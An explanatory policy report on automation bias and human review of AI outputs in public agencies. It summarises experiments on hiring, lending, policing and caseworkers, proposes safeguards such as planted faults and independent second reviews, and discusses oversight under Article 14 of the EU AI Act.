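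In summer 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" one that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

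Even when either system gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The advice had little influence, but it still changed who got the job or the loan. Participants who decided without AI advice favoured women. Those with the fair system treated men and women about equally, and those with the discriminatory system favoured men. Neither system removed the preference for Germans, which came partly from the participants themselves. A reviewer can therefore disagree with a tool nearly half the time and still pass on its bias.

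The researchers had told participants that the generic system took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it no less than the fair system. But following either system would have earned most of them more money than their own choices, so some may have followed the generic one knowingly. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Staff at an agency that rewards speed might do the same.

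Gaudeul and colleagues build on three experiments in the Netherlands that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. The experiments separate automation bias from deference to advice in general. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, those who thought it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who thought it came from an expert.

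The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert, which is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

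Human reviewers may still over-rely on software despite these results. Staff who defer to software as much as to experts have no special bias towards machines, but they will still pass on the software's mistakes.

Dutch police officers behaved much like the participants in the second experiment. In *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), officers used a mock system that recommended where or how to police. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. That gives some protection against a faulty system, but it also makes it harder for an accurate one to correct an officer's prejudice. An investigator who already suspects the man in a custody photograph suggested by software may trust the match too much.

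Over-reliance may be worst where people have no firm view of their own and no easy way to form one, which would explain the contrast with the Los Angeles caseworkers. German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* gave similar explanations, citing the breadth of general practice, the lack of colleagues to ask, inexperience and the persuasive fluency of the AI's text.

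### Changing what staff see, and when

One safeguard is to have staff record their own judgement before they see the tool's output. This gives them an answer to defend, and a difference between the two answers prompts them to look again. The gain could be large, because on easy questions in the caseworker trial, a bad suggestion led about 60 in every 100 people who could have answered correctly to give a wrong answer. The trial did not test an answer-first version, so it is unknown how many of them would have kept their answer. Police officers prefer advice that matches their own view, which suggests that staff who answer first would also reject more good advice.

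Asking staff for their own judgement before they see the AI output takes time. An asylum caseworker who reads the whole transcript before opening the summary saves no reading time. An agency could ask for a judgement first in a random one in 20 cases, which would also give it an up-to-date measure of how accurate staff are without the tool. It could then compare first and final answers to count how often staff changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they did the reverse.

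Where a tool only selects cases, the agency can hide its scores and flags from staff, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does with benefit advances. Scores can influence people. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a better grade made an applicant more likely to be chosen, even after the researchers controlled for the applicant's characteristics. Hiding the score takes little effort, but staff lose a hint about which cases deserve the most time. Agencies can't hide the output when it is a summary, a medical note or an answer, because staff need to see it.

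Links to the source passage make each check quicker. A caseworker who can click on "the claimant was detained in 2019" and go straight to that line of the transcript is more likely to check it than one who has to search 50 pages. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to a tool when its output was harder to verify. The asylum summaries in the 2024 pilot had no such links.

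Links to sources lead only to what the tool included, so they don't help staff notice omissions, and they may reassure people who never click on them. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier work in which citations increased participants' trust, and they are still studying whether citations increase accuracy. Nava included direct citations in the caseworkers' chatbot and tested it in a 14-week live pilot. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the evaluation, reports that use tended to decline over time and that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40%. That figure seems to be the trial's gain of 21 percentage points divided by the control group's 49%, and it comes from the prepared suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the links help. Logging how often staff open a link, and whether they notice when one leads to the wrong passage, would take almost no effort.

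Explaining why the tool reached its conclusion has often failed to reduce over-reliance. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch officers' trust. The Joint Research Centre showed its participants how much each characteristic counted for or against an applicant, and they still followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations even raised trust in wrong recommendations in some studies. Unlike a link, which lets a reviewer check the claim itself, an explanation is more output from the same tool.

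### Measuring how many errors staff catch

A second review of randomly chosen cases measures the first officer's catch rate if the second officer works from the original file without seeing the tool's output or the first officer's decision. In a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 summaries in the earlier example, about 45 would be flawed. If comparing the summaries with the second officer's notes reveals 36 of these, and the first officer had caught 29 of the 36, the first officer's estimated catch rate is 29/36, or 81%, with a confidence interval of 65% to 90%.

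The estimate is too high if both officers miss the same faults. Suppose 15 of the 45 flawed summaries contained faults too subtle for either officer to notice, and each officer caught 90% of the other 30. The comparison would then give a catch rate of about 90%, when the true rate was 60%. A reviewer with more time or specialist knowledge would reduce this problem.

Second reviews of a small sample protect few people directly. In the example, the second officer finds seven of the roughly 180 flawed summaries that the first officer let through over the year. If each file takes 72 minutes, roughly what caseworkers needed for a transcript without the tool, the reviews would take 600 hours. They are worth that time as a way to measure the catch rate, but they are a poor way to stop errors.

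Reviewing every case twice protects people if the reviews are independent. If two officers each independently catch 80% of 900 flawed outputs, only 36 get through both reviews. If the second officer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, 180 get through, even though the agency has paid for two reviews.

Planted test cases are a cheaper way to measure the catch rate. In airport X-ray screening, software inserts images of fictional weapons into pictures of real luggage. Screeners who miss one find out straight away, and managers learn who needs more training. An agency could similarly plant known faults in summaries, such as a wrong date or an omitted episode of violence.

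Planted faults also help when real ones are rare. If one in 1,000 outputs is flawed, 10,000 outputs contain only ten real faults. Adding 100 planted ones means staff meet a fault about once in 90 outputs, which gives them a reason to keep looking. If they catch 80 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 71% to 87%. Ten real faults would be too few to measure it that precisely.

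No agency in the earlier sections has reported planting faults in a language model's output to see whether staff catch them, so the evidence is indirect. Gosciak and colleagues and Dratsch and colleagues did essentially the same thing in experiments and measured catch rates within weeks. The main danger is that a planted fault reaches a real case, so the software has to reveal it as soon as the officer signs the summary, and sensitive decisions are better tested on closed files. Faults that a tester invents may also be easier to spot than the tool's own, so the agency should reuse real errors from its sampled evaluations. Staff will reasonably want to know beforehand that they will be tested and whether the results will count against them.

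### Sign-off, training and workload

A sign-off, such as the one Ontario's auditors recommended for AI medical notes, requires a named person to confirm that they have reviewed the output. It takes a few seconds and records who was responsible, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it makes people read more closely. Most of the German trainees said that doctors remained responsible for clinical decisions, yet three of them acknowledged that they had come close to being strongly influenced by a chatbot's output. Asylum caseworkers who told interviewers that the summaries had not influenced them may also have believed what they said.

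A sign-off is more useful if the software also logs how long the document was open, since a reviewer who approves a 50-page transcript 20 seconds after opening it has not read it.

The US memorandum M-25-21 requires training for people who operate high-impact AI, and EU law requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to support AI literacy among their staff (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Training could include the tool's measured error rate. The Los Angeles caseworkers had no idea how accurate their chatbot was and could not find out for themselves.

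A general warning to be careful can backfire. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found that people who trusted the chatbot more gave more accurate answers when it was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. Lowering everyone's trust would therefore remove some of the benefit along with the harm. For example, if a tool gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, a warning that makes staff correct 30 more of the 100 wrong answers but replace 60 of the right ones with mistakes would add 30 errors overall. Gosciak and colleagues recommend more research on warnings and confidence scores, but note that earlier studies found limited evidence that warnings work.

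Giving staff error rates for each kind of content avoids part of this problem because they know where to check most closely. A doctor who knows that an AI scribe often gets drug names wrong can check every drug name and read the rest at normal speed. To get those rates, the agency needs to evaluate a sample of the tool's output, and repeat the evaluation whenever the supplier changes the model. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clear guidelines on when to override a tool. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study had asked for those guidelines and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

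Workload limits protect the time staff have to check AI output. Suppose an officer has six hours a day for cases and needs 49 minutes for each with the tool's help, enough for seven cases. If managers raise the target to ten because the tool saves time, the officer has 36 minutes per case, and checking is the easiest part of the job to cut. Interviews and common sense support the idea that staff under pressure accept more output unchecked, but none of the experiments varied the workload, so there is no good estimate of the effect's size. Agencies will like this safeguard least, because it gives up part of the time saving they bought the tool for. They could at least decide how many minutes a proper check takes before they set the target.

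### Is a "human in the loop" a safeguard?

Officials often describe a tool as safe because there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews its output or makes the final decision. Testing that claim requires scores on the same cases for staff alone, the tool alone and staff using the tool. In the caseworker trial, the best chatbots raised staff scores from 49% to 76% but would have scored at least 96% alone, so staff using them gave worse answers than the chatbots did.

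That result would probably be different on questions that staff know well, or when the case involves facts the tool never received. For example, a caseworker who has met the claimant may know that the interpreter was poor. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they were better than a machine at judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment did not test this. People can also explain a decision to the applicant and hear an objection, which are good reasons to keep them involved even if they catch few errors.

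An agency that relies on human review to stop errors should publish the share of errors its reviewers catch, as well as the tool's error rate. If it does not know that share, the cautious assumption is that most flawed outputs get through. In the caseworker trial, when the tool's suggestion was wrong, 81% of the caseworkers' answers were wrong too.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools used in biometrics, migration and access to essential services. A tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably count as high-risk. The UK is no longer in the EU, so the Act does not bind the Home Office or the British police. The current text is on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026.

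Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some of the measures may be built into the system and others left to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
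- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it

The article is unusual in naming the bias, but it asks only for awareness and sets no standard for performance. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that one system could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the other. A provider could satisfy the wording by putting a warning on the screen, which is among the least promising safeguards. The forum post on human oversight criticises the article for this, arguing that research has exposed serious problems with human oversight but offers no clear solution. That is a little too pessimistic, since agencies could already use planted cases to measure how many errors staff catch. On a stricter reading, the requirement that people can "effectively"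 oversee the system already implies some evidence of this kind.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If they work independently, this is one of the stronger safeguards. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where governments are most likely to use such systems.

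These rules do not apply to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards, as Data Protection Report explains. Providers that follow the standards will be legally presumed to comply, so the standards bodies will largely decide whether "effective" oversight means a warning on a screen or a measured rate of catching errors.

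The amended Act lets providers test stand-alone high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, alone or with the organisations that will use them, so agencies can take part (EUR-Lex). By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after release. If the template included a field for the share of planted errors that staff caught, agencies would have a reason to collect that figure.
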